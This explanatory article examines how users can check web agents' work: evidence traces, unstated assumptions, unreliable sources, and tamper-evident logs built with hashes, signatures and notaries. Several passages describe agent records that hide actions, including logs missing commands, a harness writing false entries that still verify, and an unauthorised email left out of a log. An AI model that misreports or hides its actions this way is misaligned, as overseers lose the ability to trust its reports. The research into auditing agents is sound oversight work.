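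A checker's verdict is therefore most useful when it comes with evidence the user can look at. As with a checklist, a user who saw the text from the location box could catch the Detroit mistake even if the checker had passed it.

The user may also have stricter standards than the checker. Rosset and colleagues designed the outcome score around the user's main aim, so they assume that someone who asks for a table through the booking site Resy will usually accept one through OpenTable. A user with credit to spend on Resy would have to check which site the agent used.

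## What can none of these records show?

Even a complete and accurate record covers only what the agent did. If a cheaper apartment was on a website the agent never opened, no log, screenshot or evidence trace will contain it.

### Searches the agent didn't make

A user might ask for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit without naming a website. If the agent searches Detroit on Apartments.com, applies the student filter, sorts by price and reports the first listing, an evidence trace would let the user confirm these steps. But it would show only that the apartment was the cheapest on Apartments.com, and a university housing board might list a cheaper one.

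If an agent says it has found the cheapest apartment, a user can prove it wrong by finding one that is cheaper. Proving it right is much harder, because the user has to know they have seen every apartment. The same problem affects any answer that depends on "cheapest", "all" or "none".

When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their linked checklist, all twelve participants felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. Three wondered whether it had missed more legitimate sources, and four thought they would still need a search engine. In the team's earlier test of condensed displays, one participant complained that citations keep the reader following the path the agent took.

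The simplest remedy is for the user to search independently, preferably on a different website or with different search terms. Finding no cheaper apartment is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one if it existed. Searching again also takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A second agent could do the search instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying several paths and showing the user the range of results. But two agents using the same model and search engine may miss the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

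Two lists of results can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same formula works for search results:

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items each agent found, and m is the number that both found. If one agent finds five tuna recipes and another finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is 7.5. Together they found seven, so few are probably missing. The formula assumes the searches are independent. If both agents skip the same part of the site, the estimate will be too low.

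Some researchers also propose listing the paths the agent didn't take. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest summarising dead ends, and Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the alternatives an agent considered when the answer is a matter of preference. Such a list could show that the housing board had blocked the agent, which HANSEL's trace would currently leave out. But the list can't include a website the agent never considered.

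An automatic checker can sometimes use the request to work out which pages an agent missed. The Universal Verifier could fault an agent for looking at only one division of a hockey conference because the conference has two. A checker can't do the same when the request is to find an apartment in Detroit, because nobody has a list of every website that might advertise one.

### Assumptions the agent didn't state

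An agent often has to fill in details that the user left out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that Magentic-UI made opposite assumptions about where a family lived for two Seattle attractions that charge Washington residents a different price. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, and that they didn't for the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

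The agent's assumption about where the family lived seems to have depended on each website's layout. The researchers noticed that the answers benchmarks treat as correct also follow the easiest path. For example, the expected answer to a question about shipping prices assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home, because changing that would mean ticking a box. An automatic score based on that answer would reward the agent for leaving the box unticked.

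A user can prevent some of these guesses by giving more detail. The version of the museum question in the study by Zhang and colleagues states that the family lives in Washington. But users often don't know which details matter until they see the website. The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

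Listing the agent's assumptions helps because a line such as "not Washington residents" is easier to notice than an empty box. In the test of condensed displays, two participants used the list to find errors. In the later study, three participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them.

A short list of assumptions may be incomplete. Its writer can include only the assumptions they notice, and an agent that ignored a tick box may not recognise that it made a choice. The linked checklist showed the number of assumptions, but a low number could mean either that the agent assumed little or that the list was missing some. Two participants worried about this when they saw few assumptions or none.

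The agent could also ask the user clarifying questions. Six participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted more of these, and two of the six wanted them grouped into one interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would overburden users, so the software would have to select the decisions that matter.

For an important assumption, the agent could report what the family would save under each possibility, as residents and as non-residents. This works for one or two assumptions, but ten yes-or-no assumptions would produce up to 1,024 combinations. It also can't help with an assumption that neither the agent nor the user has noticed.

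### Sources that are wrong

A record can accurately show where an answer came from even when the source is wrong. For instance, a search engine's AI-written summary might give last year's youth price for the aquarium. If the agent copied it, the screenshot would be genuine, the highlight would be in the right place, and the number would match the answer.

Eight of the twelve people who tested the condensed displays paid attention to the agent's sources. Five were concerned about AI-written summaries on search pages, and six about information taken from website titles in search results. In both cases, the agent may not have opened the page the information was supposed to come from.

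Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest highlighting the agent's references. An interface could also label each one as an official website, a reseller, a forum or an AI summary. The user could then ignore an AI summary and open the aquarium's own price list. But a label identifies only the kind of source, and an official page can be out of date. Finding the same price on two websites doesn't prove it's correct either, because one may have copied the other.

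### Standards that change

Users may also change their minds about what they want. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant tuna recipes, but they decided that five was "probably good enough". Several participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. Another asked for a comparison of several sellers when the main restaurant's website had technical problems.

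A checklist based on the original request can show a tick beside every item when the user now wants something else, or a red cross beside a requirement the user no longer cares about. Three participants in the later study wanted to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. The researchers also suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones and letting the agent continue from an earlier step after a correction.

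Editing helps once users know what they want, but they may need to see the alternatives first. A student might pay $50 more to live near campus, but can't compare the options if the record shows only the cheapest apartment. HANSEL's live pages help because the user can change the sort order and look at other listings.

### Who wrote the record?

Users usually receive the record from the company that provides the agent. The program that runs the agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the record. The provider could alter the record afterwards, but even an unaltered record can be incomplete.

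In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They also found an unintended gap in the logs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. If the model sends several commands in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single command. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looks complete. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked commands that the model had sent.

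Reading a log carefully is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, for example by removing an entry or reporting a failed test as a pass. Three people read each log, and by majority vote they identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The best language model identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

### What hashes and signatures prove

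Several techniques can make a record harder to alter. A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A hash chain applies this to a log:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each hash is computed from the current entry and the previous hash, so if someone alters an early entry, every later hash changes. The provider could still alter the entry and recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the provider needs to keep a copy of the latest hash.

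A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. A provenance standard sets out how to sign statements about where something came from and how it was made. C2PA does this for media such as photographs and video, and in-toto and SLSA do it for software.

| Technique | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file matches the one used to calculate the hash | Who made the file, or whether it is complete |
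| Signed log | The key's holder signed these exact entries | That the entries are true, or that none are missing |
| Archived page copy | What the archive received from an address at a certain time, if the archive is honest | What the agent saw with its own filters and login |
| Provenance standard | Who signed the statements about a file's origin and history | That those statements are true |

None of these techniques proves that the page was true. If the aquarium's website gives the wrong price, an archive will save the wrong price, and a signature on that copy will still be valid.

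Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log that periodically stores a commitment on a blockchain, where the operator can't quietly replace it. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies a signing format from software provenance to the record of a whole agent session and adds a timestamp from a trusted service. It notes that the software standards fit agents poorly because they assume a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent's path varies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that users still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps the log.

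*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format that combines a hash chain with optional signatures and outside timestamps, and includes a field identifying which component wrote each entry. To protect privacy, the log stores hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the raw text. A user might therefore be able to prove that a saved page hadn't changed, but couldn't read from the log which city the agent had searched. The format is a draft from one company and hasn't been adopted as a standard.

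### Why a valid log can be incomplete

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when a harness writes a false log from the start. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider, then made aider leave a model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the log after aider wrote it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger signatures can't reveal an action left out of the log. Two runs can have identical logs even if the agent did only what was logged in one, and in the other also sent an email without permission that the harness left out. Every signature is valid in both runs, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict on both and can't certify that the agent sent no unauthorised email.

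The solution is a second record from a system that the agent's operator doesn't control. In an invented example from Zhao, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the user still has to find out who sent the fourth email. If there is no second record, Zhao recommends calling the claim "undecidable" and naming the record that would settle it.

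Dai and colleagues kept a second log, outside the harness, of the harness's actions and the messages between it and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These were coding runs in a research sandbox, and no comparable test exists for consumer web agents.

Users often have a second record of a purchase, such as a shop's confirmation email or a bank statement, which can show that the agent placed an order or paid twice. They usually have no similar record of a search. If the agent works in the user's own browser, the browsing history may help, but with Google's auto browse the same company makes the browser and the agent, so the history is not an independent record.

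### Proof that a website sent the page

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious method, which can show that a page came from a particular website. An outside service called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent's computer and the website. The notary can't read the messages, but it signs a code tied to their contents. The user can later check the signature to confirm that the named website sent that response to that request.

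In the Detroit run, such a proof could show that Apartments.com had returned 10 Ferris St. in response to a search for Highland Park. If the notary was honest, the provider couldn't forge the website's response. But it could still run several searches and pass on only the one it liked, because the proof doesn't cover results the provider withholds.

The method isn't ready for ordinary browsing. Grigor and colleagues tested it on short messages to language models. The public notary they used could handle only 16 kilobytes of downloaded data per session, and their own notary could handle 64. Many web pages exceed both limits. Using a notary typically made the first message take 15% to 80% longer than normal, and by the 32nd message the time had grown to about two to eight times normal.

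The law is unlikely to give most users a better record soon. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an agent helping a student search for an apartment probably wouldn't.
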